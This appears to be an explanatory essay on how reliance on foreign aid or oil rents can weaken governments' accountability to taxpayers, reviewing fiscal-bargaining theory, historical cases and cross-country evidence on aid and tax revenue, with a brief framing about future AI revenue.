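# Aid-dependent states and accountability: what happens when governments do not need taxpayers, and what it implies for AI revenue

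## How governments are funded and why the source might matter

An aid-dependent state is one whose government could not perform its basic functions, such as repairing roads or running clinics, without foreign aid. Many of the world's poorest countries, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, have been in this position for decades. According to an old theory in political science, rulers answer to their people because they need taxes. Taxpayers can hide or withhold their money, so rulers offer something in exchange, such as services or a say in government. A government funded by foreign donors has less need of that exchange, and its citizens may have less influence over it. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether aid has this effect.

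The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. If AI systems take over much paid work, governments may rely less on taxing workers and more on AI revenue, meaning income from AI systems or their owners through taxes, fees, shareholdings or state ownership. A few companies could then supply money that now comes from millions of taxpayers.

### Where the money comes from

Most governments take between 10 and 40 per cent of national income in tax (Moore (2007), *How Does Taxation Affect the Quality of Governance?*). The usual measure is the tax ratio, tax revenue as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. In 1995–2000 the ratio averaged 13 per cent in low-income countries, 19 per cent in middle-income countries and 36 per cent in rich ones.

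Moore's list of the ways states have funded themselves includes selling titles and public offices, running salt and tobacco monopolies, drawing income from royal estates and printing money. Most of these have dwindled, and three sources now dominate: broad taxation of citizens and businesses, the surplus from exporting oil, gas and minerals, and foreign aid. Taxation requires far more work from the state than the other two. To tax incomes or sales, a government needs records of who earns and owns what, reasonably honest collectors, and some willingness among the public to pay.

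Resource revenue and aid are both outside income, meaning government income that does not depend on ordinary citizens' agreement to pay. Whether the income is legally a tax matters little. An oil company's payment may count as a tax in the national accounts, but if a handful of firms supply most of the budget, the government can fund itself without anyone else's cooperation.

Borrowing is harder to classify, because a loan lets a government spend now without going to its taxpayers, but lenders care about how it will repay. Moore points out that cheap credit in early modern Europe depended on the ruler's settlement with taxpayers, so borrowing offered little escape from bargaining with them.

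Aid comes in several forms. The standard measure, official development assistance, excludes military aid but covers grants and soft loans, which are loans on terms so much easier than the market's that more than a quarter of their value is in effect a gift. Some aid is budget support, which donors pay into the recipient government's own budget. Other aid pays for particular projects, which donors often run themselves. Bräutigam and Knack (2004) report in *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* that in Mali between 1985 and 1995, most donors set up their own project units instead of working through the ministries. The American aid agency, the World Bank and the German agency GTZ did so for all their projects there.

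But aid labelled for one project can in effect fund another. If a government has set money aside for a hospital and a donor then offers to build it, the government can spend its own money on something else, perhaps the army. The donor has then in effect paid for the army. Economists call this kind of aid fungible because it works like cash.

Donors may also require a government to meet political conditions, such as those on elections, rights or governance, before they send money. Somebody must be able to enforce these conditions by withholding money or imposing a penalty when a government breaks a rule on revenue. Donors can do this for aid, and taxpayers or a parliament can do it for taxes, but there may be nobody outside the government who can do it for oil revenue.

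### What accountability means

Accountability is citizens' ability to learn what rulers do and to reward, punish or remove them for it. A government's budget can omit much of what citizens need to know. Bräutigam and Knack report that Tanzania's 1996–97 budget left out 70 per cent of donor financing, at a time when donors were paying for more than 30 per cent of government spending.

Writers on aid often conflate accountability with democracy, responsiveness and control of corruption. Democracy is a type of regime, defined by its rules for gaining and holding office. Polity IV, a dataset that many of the statistical studies use, scores it from 0 to 10; Niger's score fell from 8 to 0 when a colonel overthrew its elected government in 1996. Responsiveness is a government's readiness to meet its citizens' needs and wishes. Moore observes that a responsive government can still decide for itself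 which needs to meet, whereas accountability gives citizens some power over that choice. Control of corruption concerns whether officials can use public money or office for private gain.

A government can provide good services without being democratic or free of corruption. The Gulf oil monarchies that the economist Hazem Beblawi described in the 1980s gave their citizens schooling, health care and much else, free or nearly free and sometimes of excellent quality. But citizens rarely demanded a say in politics, and a prince who headed a ministry could expect a share of its budget (Beblawi (1987), *The Rentier State in the Arab World*).

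Studies of aid can also disagree because they measure different things. Bräutigam and Knack scored African governments on an 18-point index of corruption, bureaucratic quality and the rule of law, and found that scores fell more where aid was higher. They also cite work by Arthur Goldsmith, who found that more aid went with more political freedom in the same region. Both findings could be right, since the index doesn't measure political freedom.

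### From parliaments to oil states to aid

The theory began as a reading of English and American history. Between 1560 and 1640 Parliament authorised about a quarter of the crown's revenue. Between 1689 and 1714, after a century of struggle with the Stuart kings, it authorised 97 per cent, according to figures that Moore takes from the historian Michael Braddick. The American colonists' complaint against London, "no taxation without representation", followed the same logic. Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, describes the European story as a trade in which monarchs gave up some authority to parliaments and in return could raise new taxes. Fiscal bargaining is the general term for rulers granting a say, or services, to people whose taxes they need.

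Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, disputes the starting point of this account, arguing that representation emerged where the state was already strong, not where a weak ruler was short of money. If that is correct, a government's need for revenue is not enough to produce a parliament. The ruler must first be able to make people pay, including the powerful.

The oil boom of the twentieth century let scholars consider the reverse case, in which a government does not need to tax its citizens. In a 1970 essay on Iran, Hossein Mahdavy defined rentier states by the payments they received directly from foreign individuals, companies and governments. Most of the essay concerned economic development, but Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that its brief closing remark proved more influential. Mahdavy remarked that a government that can grow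 without taxing its citizens is independent of them, and has money to buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers reversed the American slogan to "no representation without taxation".

Beblawi gave the idea its best-known definition in an essay for *The Rentier State*, a 1987 volume he edited with Giacomo Luciani. All economies contain some rent, by which he meant income from owning something valuable rather than from work or risk. In a rentier economy, rent predominates, it comes from abroad, only a few people take part in generating it, and the government is its main recipient. The rent must come from abroad because rent paid by one citizen to another requires a productive economy at home. The Arab oil states fitted the definition closely, since oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and employed no more than 2 or 3 per cent of their workers. What matters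 for accountability is that a rentier state gets most of its income from outside sources rather than from taxing its population.

Beblawi already counted foreign aid as a kind of rent. He attributed Egypt's heavy reliance on Soviet and then American aid to its strategic position, and called Egypt and its neighbours without much oil "semi-rentier" states. The early evidence was thin. Smith and Waldner note that early researchers did not compare rentier states with other states, and that all the countries they examined had long been autocratic, so they could not show, and mostly did not claim, that oil had caused the autocracy.

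Concern about aid has a separate, older history. American officials worried about European reliance on outside money while negotiating the Marshall Plan, the postwar programme with which modern aid began, and in the 1970s scholars coined the term "aid dependence" to describe troubles in Bangladesh and Malawi. In *Death Without Taxes*, Moore (1998) combines this concern with the rentier-state argument. He ranks state income by how far the state has earned it, which depends on how much organisational effort goes into collecting the money and whether citizens get real services for what they pay. Aid scores low on both. It also comes from many donors who compete for projects to fund, each with its own procedures, so there is no central budget for a legislature to control. Moore attributes the damage to democracy to a combination of very high dependence, states that had never relied much on their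 citizens, and the fragmented way in which donors paid. He does not conclude that aid always undermines democracy.

Bräutigam and Knack tested the argument statistically. They worry that accountability becomes a matter between the government and its donors, with citizens left out. They also acknowledge that aid can pay civil servants properly, train accountants and judges, and relieve a reforming government of a crippling shortage of cash. They cite South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana as places where aid helped to build a capable state.

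### How dependent is dependent?

Burkina Faso is often cited as an example of aid dependence. In 1985–89, aid equalled two-thirds of its government budget and 8 per cent of its GDP, according to *The curse of aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005). The number of sub-Saharan African countries receiving net aid worth more than 10 per cent of GDP rose from 13 in 1980 to 30 in 1990, and was 21 in 1998. In 1999, aid equalled more than half of government spending in 17 African countries, including Rwanda (99 per cent) and Malawi (89 per cent).

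These shares are less precise than they look. For Burkina Faso, Bräutigam and Knack report that aid averaged 103 per cent of government spending over 1982–97, while Djankov and colleagues report two-thirds for the late 1980s. Aid can exceed 100 per cent of spending because much of it never passes through the government's budget. Estimates of aid relative to the size of the economy also vary. Guinea-Bissau's aid averaged nearly 53 per cent of national income in one study and about 14 per cent of GDP in the other. The studies cover different years, and Djankov and colleagues also adjust for the low prices in poor countries, which makes those economies larger and aid a smaller share of them.

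Dependence is lower today on average, though still heavy in places. Aoyagi, Leonardi and colleagues (2026) of the International Monetary Fund report in *Aid Is Falling Fast. What Can African Countries Do?* that aid came to about 3 per cent of GDP in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, the year before donors made deep cuts. This was the highest level of any region. In the region's low-income countries the average was above 6 per cent, according to ISS Africa's *Aid cuts are a wake-up call for smarter domestic resource mobilisation*. African governments collect only about 16 per cent of GDP in tax, so aid worth 3 per cent of GDP equals nearly a fifth of a typical African government's tax revenue.

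### What the statistics can show

Much of the evidence on aid and accountability comes from cross-country regressions. A regression is a method for estimating how one quantity moves with another while holding some further quantities constant. Djankov and colleagues, for example, took 108 countries that received aid between 1960 and 1999, divided the years into five-year periods, and fitted an equation of roughly this form:

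change in democracy score = β₀ + β₁ × aid + β₂ × oil income + β₃ × rise in trade prices + β₄ × fall in trade prices + β₅ × democracy score at the start + ε

Aid and oil income are shares of GDP, and "trade prices" means the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. The main coefficient, β₁, is the average change in the democracy score associated with an extra unit of aid, among countries alike in the other listed respects. The error term, ε, stands for everything the equation leaves out.

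A negative β₁ would show that aid and democratic decline tend to occur together, but not that aid caused the decline. Donors may send more money to countries whose institutions are already failing, in which case the decline led to the aid. Or a third factor may cause both, as when a civil war wrecks institutions, stops tax collection and attracts relief money. Researchers can add war or poverty to the equation, but only if someone has measured them. In the parallel literature on oil, Smith and Waldner fault the early statistical work for trusting such additions too much.

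The data can also be unreliable. In Bräutigam and Knack's figures for 24 African countries, Sudan's tax ratio starts at 81 per cent of GDP, more than twice the average for rich countries. This is almost certainly an error, and in such a small sample one error can shift the result. Even a sound estimate is an average, and could combine harm in some countries with benefit in others.

To get better evidence of whether aid causes political change, researchers look for an instrument, a variable that shifts aid but affects the outcome in no other way. If donors chose by lottery which countries got extra money, the winners would differ from the losers only by luck, and any later difference in their politics would have to come from the aid. Donors don't hold such lotteries, so researchers look for something that resembles one. Djankov and colleagues used a country's population, its earlier income,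 and markers for places where donors had strategic interests: sub-Saharan Africa, the group of African countries with a currency linked to France's, Egypt, and Central America. They first predicted each country's aid from these instruments alone, then related changes in democracy to the predicted aid. This sets aside the part of aid that might have been a response to events in the country.

The method works only if the instruments predict aid and affect the outcome only through aid. Researchers can test the first condition, and in this case the prediction was strong. They have to argue for the second, because no test on the data can settle it. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa did receive more aid, but they also tended to have a recent colonial past and often had one-party rule after independence, either of which could have shaped their democracy regardless of what donors did.

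## Why a ruler who needs taxes gives up power, and how outside income changes the bargain

Fiscal bargaining rests on the observation that forcing people to pay tax works badly. Moore (2004), in *Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries*, gives two reasons: people resist, and collectors who use threats can easily keep much of the money. A ruler may therefore raise more by bargaining with taxpayers, though this means giving up some control over spending.

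### The terms of the bargain

How much say taxpayers get depends on how easily they could avoid paying. Bates and Lien (1985) model this formally in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*. A government that needs revenue defers to the policy preferences of the people it wants to tax so that they pay more willingly. The more mobile their assets, the better the terms they may get. Moore gives the example of a London merchant who exported Flemish cloth and could move to Amsterdam or Antwerp if the king of England treated him badly. Peasants could not take their land with them, so where wealth came from farming, rulers found it more attractive to have landlords or hired collectors squeeze the peasants.

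The usual term for paying taxes under such a bargain is "quasi-voluntary compliance," from Margaret Levi's 1988 book *Of Rule and Revenue*. People choose to pay, but the state will punish them if they don't. They are more willing to pay when the government keeps its side of the bargain and when they see others paying too. Levi (2019) has since distinguished trust that the government will keep its side from legitimacy, because citizens may find that a government delivers services reliably and still not accept its right to rule.

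Rulers and taxpayers can both gain from this bargain. Agreed taxes cost less to collect and are easier to predict, so merchants can invest and rulers can plan. An assembly of taxpayers can watch how officials raise and spend the money, and it can help the two sides find policies that suit both. For example, English merchants might vote taxes for a stronger navy to push Dutch rivals out of North America, and the crown would then collect more from the extra trade. But the ruler has to share power now for benefits that mostly come later. In early modern Europe, war pushed rulers to take that risk, because stronger neighbours conquered states that could not pay for their defence.

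Taxpayers who vote money for weapons also run a risk, because the ruler may use the weapons to take the next tax by force. Moore suggests that Britain's merchants could accept this risk because much of their money went to the navy, which is poorly suited to repressing people at home. Taxpayers need some reason like this to believe that the ruler will keep the bargain.

Bargaining over taxes does not give everyone an equal say. In Bates and Lien's model, private-sector groups can gain control over policy, depending on how well each can escape the tax. The rich may also escape taxation altogether, which leaves the people best able to demand something in return with no reason to do so. *Building Leviathan*, a 2002 article on taxation and state capacity, warns that taxation may not lead to effective demands on authoritarian rulers in the many developing countries where economic elites pay little.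 Dom (2018), in *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa*, notes that many African governments rely heavily on corporate income tax and on taxes that larger businesses withhold. Business associations have formed in response, but the apparent growth in tax exemptions suggests that governments have become more responsive only to a few business interests.

### How taxes lead to accountability

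Rulers and taxpayers can negotiate openly, as the English crown and Parliament did. Wilson Prichard, a political scientist who compared Ghana, Kenya and Ethiopia in a 2015 book, calls this direct bargaining. Dom summarises two less direct routes from the same book. First, taxpayers who cannot negotiate may avoid paying, which weakens the government's finances until it, or a successor, has to make concessions. This is roughly what happened in France, where a bankrupt monarchy had to summon the Estates General in 1789. Second, taxation can draw people into politics and lead them to organise, even if they win nothing at first. The American colonists' resistance to British taxes fits this pattern.

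In a modern example, Ghana's government replaced its sales taxes with a value-added tax at short notice in 1995, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund. Large protests against the tax soon widened into demands for political change. The long-serving finance minister resigned, and Prichard argues that the protests also pushed the government towards more accountable rule.

Kenya's 2024 protests contain elements of all these routes. In June, young Kenyans organised online against a Finance Bill that would have raised a range of taxes. Parliament passed it on 25 June, crowds broke into the parliament building, and police shot protesters dead. The next day President William Ruto refused to sign the bill, and in July he dismissed nearly all of his cabinet. His retreat was a direct concession to people resisting a tax. It also left the budget short of revenue, so the resistance weakened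 the government's finances. The protesters went on to demand action on corruption and police killings, and Ruto's resignation. But stopping a tax does not guarantee people a lasting say over spending, and in December parliament passed another law that brought back some of the abandoned measures.

In both countries, people knew that a tax was coming. Governments can avoid some of this pressure by choosing taxes that people barely notice. Dom cites experiments in which taxpayers respond to how visible a tax is, and expects direct taxes, such as income tax, to provoke more demands than taxes hidden in prices. Ghana is a partial exception. A value-added tax is usually hard to see once it is in place, but introducing one there was a major political event.

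### What outside income changes

*Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) distinguishes two ways outside income can upset the bargain. First, the government has less need to bargain, and untaxed citizens may have less reason to make demands. Second, the government can use the money to buy support through patronage (jobs, contracts and favours for loyal people) or to pay for repression.

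Citizens demand less of a government that doesn't tax them partly because they feel less entitled to. Moore suggests that people who pay no direct tax are less likely to enter politics feeling that the government is spending "their" money. He also thinks that tax disputes teach people to compromise, because the two sides can split the difference. Without these disputes, politics has more room for conflicts over morality and values, where compromise is harder. A state that stops collecting taxes may also lose its presence in the countryside, and rebels can then collect taxes there.

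The added means matter most when rulers control the money and can hide it. According to Moore, control of the government in oil states is worth so much that rivals are tempted to seize it, which makes rulers even less willing to share it. When a few companies supply the revenue, officials can also keep it out of the published budget. Under President Suharto, Indonesia's state oil company, Pertamina, was almost a second state with its own finances.

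Moore drew most of this from oil states and called the understanding of states that live on aid "relatively rudimentary". Distinguishing weaker demands from taxpayers from extra money for the ruler is especially useful for aid, because aid can cause one without the other. A clinic that a donor builds and runs gives a president little to hand out, though it may spare the government from raising taxes for clinics. Budget support and fungible aid can do both kinds of harm, since they replace taxes and free up cash. Prichard and colleagues similarly argue that even in a country that produces a lot of oil, a government that captures little of the proceeds gains neither independence from taxpayers nor money for patronage.

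Selectorate theory, which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues developed, explains why some rulers spend such money on citizens and others on cronies. The selectorate is everyone with some part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in office, which might be a few generals in a dictatorship or millions of voters in a democracy. A leader can reward each member of a small coalition privately, but in a large coalition each member's share would be too small, so the leader does better with public goods, such as roads and schools, that benefit supporters and everyone else.

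Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added the threat of revolution. A leader who fears one can either placate people with more public goods or cut the ones that help them organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. Cutting these reduces tax revenue, because people who cannot communicate and meet freely produce less to tax. A leader funded by aid or oil loses much less. On this account, the same aid should do more damage under a small coalition than in an established democracy, where the leader still has to satisfy millions of voters.

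### A worked example

An invented example shows how outside income can change a ruler's choice even when nobody spends it on repression. Let T be a country's tax potential, the amount its government would collect if everyone paid in full, and let accountability, a, run from 0 to 1. Taxpayers pay the share 0.4 + 0.5a, so the ruler can force 40 per cent of T out of them with no accountability at all, and gets 90 per cent with full accountability. Outside income, A, arrives regardless and without conditions. Accountability has a price, because oversight removes a share 0.5a of all government money from the ruler's control. The ruler chooses a to make the remaining money as large as possible:

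money the ruler controls = (1 − 0.5a) × (0.4T + 0.5Ta + A)

The first bracket shrinks as accountability rises, while the second grows. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives 0.3T − 0.5A − 0.5Ta = 0, so the best choice is

a = 0.6 − A/T, or 0 if that is negative.

With T = 100, the results are:

| Outside income (A) | Accountability the ruler chooses (a) | Tax collected | All government money | Money the ruler controls |
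|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 55 | 85 | 72.25 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

Without outside income, conceding accountability of 0.6 raises tax revenue from 40 to 70 and leaves the ruler controlling 49 instead of 40. With outside income of 60, the same concession would still raise tax revenue by 30, but oversight would cover the outside income too. The ruler would control 91 instead of 100, and so concedes nothing.

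This result depends on citizens being able to oversee all the government's money. If they could oversee only the taxes, the ruler would maximise (1 − 0.5a) × (0.4T + 0.5Ta) + A. The best a would then be 0.6 however large A is, because the ruler's choice doesn't affect A. Citizens would keep their bargain over taxes, but as A grew, that bargain would cover a smaller share of government money.

Even with oversight limited to taxes, outside income could matter if accountability had a drawback for the ruler besides lost money, such as a higher chance of losing office. A ruler who already has plenty of money might not take that risk for a little more tax revenue. This assumes that each extra unit of money is worth less to a richer ruler. If it were always worth the same, the gain from taxing would be as attractive as before, and outside income would again change nothing.

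Repression affects how much the ruler can take by force, which the example sets at 40 per cent. If better-equipped police raise this to 60 per cent, the ruler's best choice of accountability becomes 0.4 − A/T. With outside income of 30, accountability then falls from 0.3 to 0.1. In this example, a ruler who is better at forcing people to pay concedes less, though some historians of medieval Europe think the opposite happened.

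### Did weak rulers really create parliaments?

Boucoyannis's case that representation needed a strong state rests largely on England, where the crown's ability to tax came before Parliament. England was already the most centralised state in Europe when Parliament took shape between 1216 and 1295. The barons who forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215 were reacting to almost two decades of extortionate demands. Only two of the charter's sixty-three articles concerned taxation, and later versions left both out. Most of the others dealt with courts, property and administration.

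Representation began as a duty. The English king ordered counties and towns to send representatives with full powers to bind their communities, so that nobody at home could reject the decision afterwards. French communities were better at refusing. Their delegates often said they had no authority to agree without going back to consult, and some assemblies even won refunds when an expected war did not come. But they never obtained a lasting national parliament, and the Estates General did not meet between 1614 and 1789. Boucoyannis attributes the difference to English kings' power to compel nobles to attend and pay, which gave the most powerful people in the country a reason to work together to limit the crown. Where kings could negotiate only with towns, the assemblies were too weak to last.

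In *Kings as Judges* (2021), Boucoyannis argues that parliaments were founded on justice rather than taxation. Kings asked for taxes too irregularly to sustain an institution, but people always had grievances and brought them as petitions to Parliament, which was also a court. Nobles had reason to attend regularly, so when a king needed money, an assembly that included the powerful was already meeting.

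Michael Herb raised a related objection in 2003, arguing that the link between taxation and representation reflected institutions peculiar to early modern Europe. Moore has a similar doubt about Britain, where merchants could bargain together because they already had a parliament that represented large taxpayers and overseas traders. Without that parliament, some might have made separate deals with the crown.

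Defenders of the bargain can partly answer this. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato trace parliaments to councils of nobles, and argue that kings negotiated there because coercion raised little from people who could move their wealth or knew more about it than the king did. They describe something like a market for town representation, in which kings asked a price and merchants made bids. Their account explains why towns gained seats in so many places, but Boucoyannis's evidence concerns where those seats remained worth having. Towns in León had representatives from the late 1180s, well before England's did, yet the Spanish kingdoms still became absolute monarchies.

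The English crown collected three to four times as much per head as the French crown between 1200 and 1498, according to *Power over the most Powerful*, a University of Oxford essay by Boucoyannis. These heavy taxes are weaker evidence against the bargain than they may seem, because the theory also predicts that people who have a say will pay more, as they do in the worked example. The order of events is harder for the theory to explain, since much of the crown's power to tax came before Parliament could have increased it.

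The two sides disagree less about what happened once parliaments existed. Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may have been central to how parliaments survived, gained rights and came to include more people. Levi, quoted by Dom, likewise wrote in 1999 that tax bargaining explains "proto-democracy" better than democracy. Bargaining therefore seems to explain how an existing assembly gains power better than it explains how a country gets an assembly.

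For aid-dependent states, this is only partly encouraging. Moore notes that nearly every country now has a legislature with powers over the budget, so taxpayers have somewhere to bargain. But many governments still cannot tax their most powerful citizens, and Boucoyannis expects people to demand accountability once they already have to pay taxes. Unlike medieval kings, modern rulers can buy weapons on world markets and keep money in foreign banks, and they rarely risk losing their country to a better-funded neighbour. A government that loses its aid might therefore become poorer without becoming more accountable, unless it can first build a tax system that reaches the rich.

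## Does aid reduce the taxes a government collects?

The argument that aid weakens accountability starts from the idea that governments tax less when donors give them more. Economists have tested this many times and still disagree. If aid doesn't reduce taxes, it may still pay for patronage, but taxpayers have as much reason as before to ask for something in return.

A dollar of aid need not replace a dollar of tax, because a government can balance its budget in several ways:

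taxes + other domestic revenue + grants + aid loans + other borrowing = spending

If grants rise by 10, the government can collect 10 less in tax, borrow 10 less, spend 10 more, or do some of each. Aid can also push taxes up, because some donors pay for a project only if the government adds money of its own, as Clements, Gupta and colleagues (2004) point out in *Foreign Aid*.

### Evidence that aid replaces taxes

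Most studies compare countries using some version of this equation, with one observation for each country in each year:

ln(tax ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × income per head + β₂ × agriculture + β₃ × industry + β₄ × imports + β₅ × exports + β₆ × aid + ε

The first five variables stand in for how much there is to tax. Small farms, for instance, are hard to tax, while imports are easier because they arrive through a few ports. Because of the logarithm, ln, the coefficients describe percentage changes in the tax ratio. If β₆ is negative, countries with more aid collect less tax than expected given their economies.

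Clements and colleagues, most of them economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied 107 aid recipients using data from 1970 to 2000. They separated grants from loans, since a government that has to repay a loan has a reason to keep collecting taxes. More loans were associated with higher domestic revenue, and more grants with lower revenue. Grants averaged 4 per cent of GDP, and the table gives their estimates of the effect of doubling that share.

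| Estimate | Fall in domestic revenue (percentage points of GDP) | Revenue lost per extra dollar of grants |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 1.1 | 28 cents |
| All countries, allowing for revenue to change slowly | 0.4 | 10 cents |
| More corrupt half of countries | 1.3 | about 33 cents |
| Most corrupt quarter | 3.8 | about 95 cents |

Clements and colleagues call the average effect modest. The estimate in the last row is much more worrying, because it implies grants to the most corrupt governments add almost nothing to what those governments can spend. One explanation they offer is that powerful groups press for tax exemptions once aid arrives. Donors would then in effect be paying for tax breaks for the rich. But the estimate is based on a quarter of the sample, at most about 27 countries.

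Benedek, Crivelli and colleagues (2014), in *Foreign Aid and Revenue*, repeated the analysis for 118 countries between 1980 and 2009. Grants were again associated with lower taxes, while loans were not, and the link was again strongest in poor countries and those with weak institutions. The overall link had weakened, which they attribute to governments' greater efforts to raise revenue.

They also found that higher grants were associated with less revenue from income tax, value-added tax and excise duty, but more from trade taxes. This mix may matter as much for accountability as the total. A government that moved from income tax to tariffs, which customs officers collect at the port, could raise the same amount while bargaining with far fewer taxpayers. However, aid may not be the cause, since poor countries receive more aid and rely more on trade taxes anyway.

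To isolate aid's effect on taxes, economists studying 93 countries built instruments for aid by multiplying each recipient's closeness to each donor, in distance, religion and colonial history, by the donor's total aid. If France expands its aid budget, for example, its former colonies will probably receive more, regardless of how much tax they collect. As a further check, the economists used the extra aid that some countries received after Iran's 1979 revolution. They estimated that a rise in aid of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely aid levels vary, cuts the ratio of tax to GDP by 0.52 percentage points. For a government that collects 16 per cent of GDP, the African average, that is about 3 per cent of its tax revenue.

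This is better evidence of cause than a simple comparison, but it may not isolate the effect of aid. A donor whose economy is booming may give more aid to its neighbours and former colonies and also trade more with them, and trade affects tax revenue directly.

### Attempts to reproduce the result

A drought can cut tax revenue and bring in emergency grants in the same year, so aid and taxes can be negatively linked even if aid has no effect on taxes. In *Aid and tax revenue*, Clist and Morrissey (2011) studied 82 countries between 1970 and 2005 and found a negative link within the same year, but no robust negative effect beyond that. From the mid-1980s, if grants were linked to any change in taxes, it was an increase. But Clements and colleagues' result had held when they used aid from earlier years, so allowing for a delay did not settle whether aid reduces taxes.

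Clist (2014), in *Foreign Aid And Domestic Taxation*, found a more basic problem in the data. Benedek and colleagues had shared the tax figures behind the 2012 version of their study, but Clist could not reproduce their results from them. The figures came from seven sources with different definitions. A country's figure changed by an average of 1.3 percentage points of GDP when it came from the same source two years running, and by an average of 4.9 points in the 96 cases where the source changed. Much of the apparent rise or fall in taxation was therefore due to a change in how it was measured. This is especially damaging because Benedek and colleagues used a statistical method that relies on year-to-year changes.

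The largest single source measured total government revenue, including grants from donors, rather than tax. Clist treats this as a flaw in the case for displacement, but it probably biases the results against finding displacement, since a grant automatically raises the figure used for tax. It also casts doubt on some of Clist's own results. When Clist analysed the sources separately and then combined two of them in one model, three estimates for grants were positive and statistically significant, and two of those used this series.

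The International Centre for Tax and Development spent three years making the figures consistent, and its new dataset avoids most of these problems. Clist used it and found only a weak negative link between grants and taxes in the same year, which disappeared with a lag of one or two years. Morrissey, Prichard and Torrance (2014) used the same dataset in *Aid and Taxation* and could not reproduce either IMF team's findings. Prichard's own work supports the idea of tax bargaining, so this failure to reproduce the findings did not come only from sceptics of the theory.

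In a chapter also called *Aid and Taxation*, Morrissey and Torrance (2015) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between aid and the tax ratio across 89 countries from 1980 to 2010. The simplest method produced a negative effect, but they could remove it by changing the method or the assumed delay between aid and its effect. They were equally sceptical of the positive effects Morrissey had earlier reported with Clist, and concluded that no general claim in either direction is credible.

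Aid can displace taxes in some countries even if its average effect is near zero. Morrissey and Torrance found that where institutions were weak, grants were associated with lower taxes five years later, though not ten years later. They think this may be because poverty, low taxes, weak institutions and high aid tend to occur together. That is plausible, but both IMF teams also found the largest effects in badly governed countries. Many aid-dependent states are badly governed, so we can learn little about them from an average for all developing countries.

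Better methods have not brought agreement either. Abrams Tagem's *The economics and politics of foreign aid and domestic revenue* covers 84 countries between 1980 and 2013 and allows the effect to differ between countries. It finds that aid and taxes rise together in the long run, and that the causation runs from aid to taxes. The study that used distance to donors was also designed to identify causation, but it reached the opposite conclusion. Omitted variables may explain some of the disagreement. In *Does Aid Hinder Tax Efforts?*, Alonso and Garcimartín found that aid had no significant effect once they accounted for income inequality.

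### Donors who want governments to tax

None of these equations measures what donors ask for in return. Donors often pay for computers, training and new tax agencies, and may insist on tax reform as a condition of aid, which can raise revenue. But donors have also pressed governments to cut tariffs, which often lowers revenue for a time. Tax revenue could therefore rise in one country and fall in another that receives the same amount of aid, because their donors asked for different policies.

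Morrissey and Torrance also doubt that aid is the easy option for a government. Officials have to meet many donors, account to each of them and accept some influence over policy, while taxpayers in low-income countries can demand very little. A ruler who values independence may therefore prefer taxes. That would make aid less likely to displace taxes, but it would raise a different problem for the theory of fiscal bargaining, since the ruler would prefer taxes because taxpayers have so little say.

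Studies of single countries can track the relationship between aid and taxes more closely. Mascagni and Timmis (2017), in *The Fiscal Effects of Aid in Ethiopia*, used finance ministry records from 1961 to 2010, which cover the rule of an emperor, a military socialist regime and the government that overthrew it. They counted only aid that passed through the government's budget, because this is the closest substitute for taxes. Over the long run, a 1 per cent increase in grants was associated with an increase of about 0.9 per cent in taxes, and loans were also associated with higher taxes. Grants seemed to adjust to taxes more than taxes adjusted to grants, which would happen if donors gave more to a government that was reforming its tax system.

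There are two reasons for caution. Mascagni and Timmis measured the amount of tax rather than the tax ratio, and a growing economy can raise tax revenue even if the government takes no larger share. Ethiopia is also an unusual case. It was never a colony, apart from the Italian occupation of 1936–41, and they argue that pride in this independence led its governments to put taxes ahead of aid. Its history also shows that a state can tax steadily without conceding much to taxpayers. The emperor and the socialist regime both made raising revenue a priority while keeping a repressive political system without independent institutions.

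Ghana's tax revenue, in 1995 prices, fell from about $700 million in 1970 to $160 million in 1983, then rose to almost $1.2 billion in 1998, according to *The Fiscal Effects of Aid in Ghana* (Osei, Morrissey and Lloyd, 2005). Aid grew from about 16 per cent of government spending before 1983 to about 50 per cent afterwards. Osei and colleagues conclude that aid was associated with more taxation and less domestic borrowing. Some of the increase in tax revenue probably came from the recovery after Ghana's economic collapse, and aid may have supported that recovery without necessarily causing it.

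The IMF pressed for the value-added tax that Ghanaians protested against in 1995. In doing so, it helped to start the kind of dispute between a government and its taxpayers that outside income is supposed to prevent.

Evidence from other African countries is mixed. In an earlier version of their paper, *Fiscal Effects of Aid in Ethiopia*, Mascagni and Timmis review research that found aid increased domestic revenue in Uganda over the long run, and no solid evidence that it displaced such revenue in Malawi. In Kenya, researchers concluded that aid loans had substituted for taxes, whereas the IMF teams had expected that problem from grants.

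### The aid cuts of 2025

Past aid cuts offer little evidence that governments tax more when they lose aid, which is what we would expect if aid had been holding taxes down. In *What Does Aid Do to Fiscal Policy?*, Combes, Ouedraogo and Tapsoba (2016) identified large, lasting shifts in aid to 59 developing countries between 1960 and 2010. Large increases lowered taxes, usually only temporarily, but large reductions tended to leave both tax and spending ratios unchanged. When aid to Ghana slowed in the 1990s, the government was reluctant to cut spending in the election years of 1992 and 1996, and it borrowed much more at home.

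The aid cuts that began in 2025 are a harsher test. The United States paused its aid programmes in January and cancelled 83 per cent of its aid agency's contracts in March, and several other donors also announced cuts. Early estimates suggest that bilateral aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by about 26 per cent in a single year. Humanitarian funding worldwide fell by about 36 per cent, or more than $15 billion, according to CIPS's *2025* (2026). These cuts are useful to researchers because, as Aoyagi and colleagues note, they came from decisions in donor countries rather than changes in the countries that lost the money, so a fall in African tax revenue cannot have caused them.

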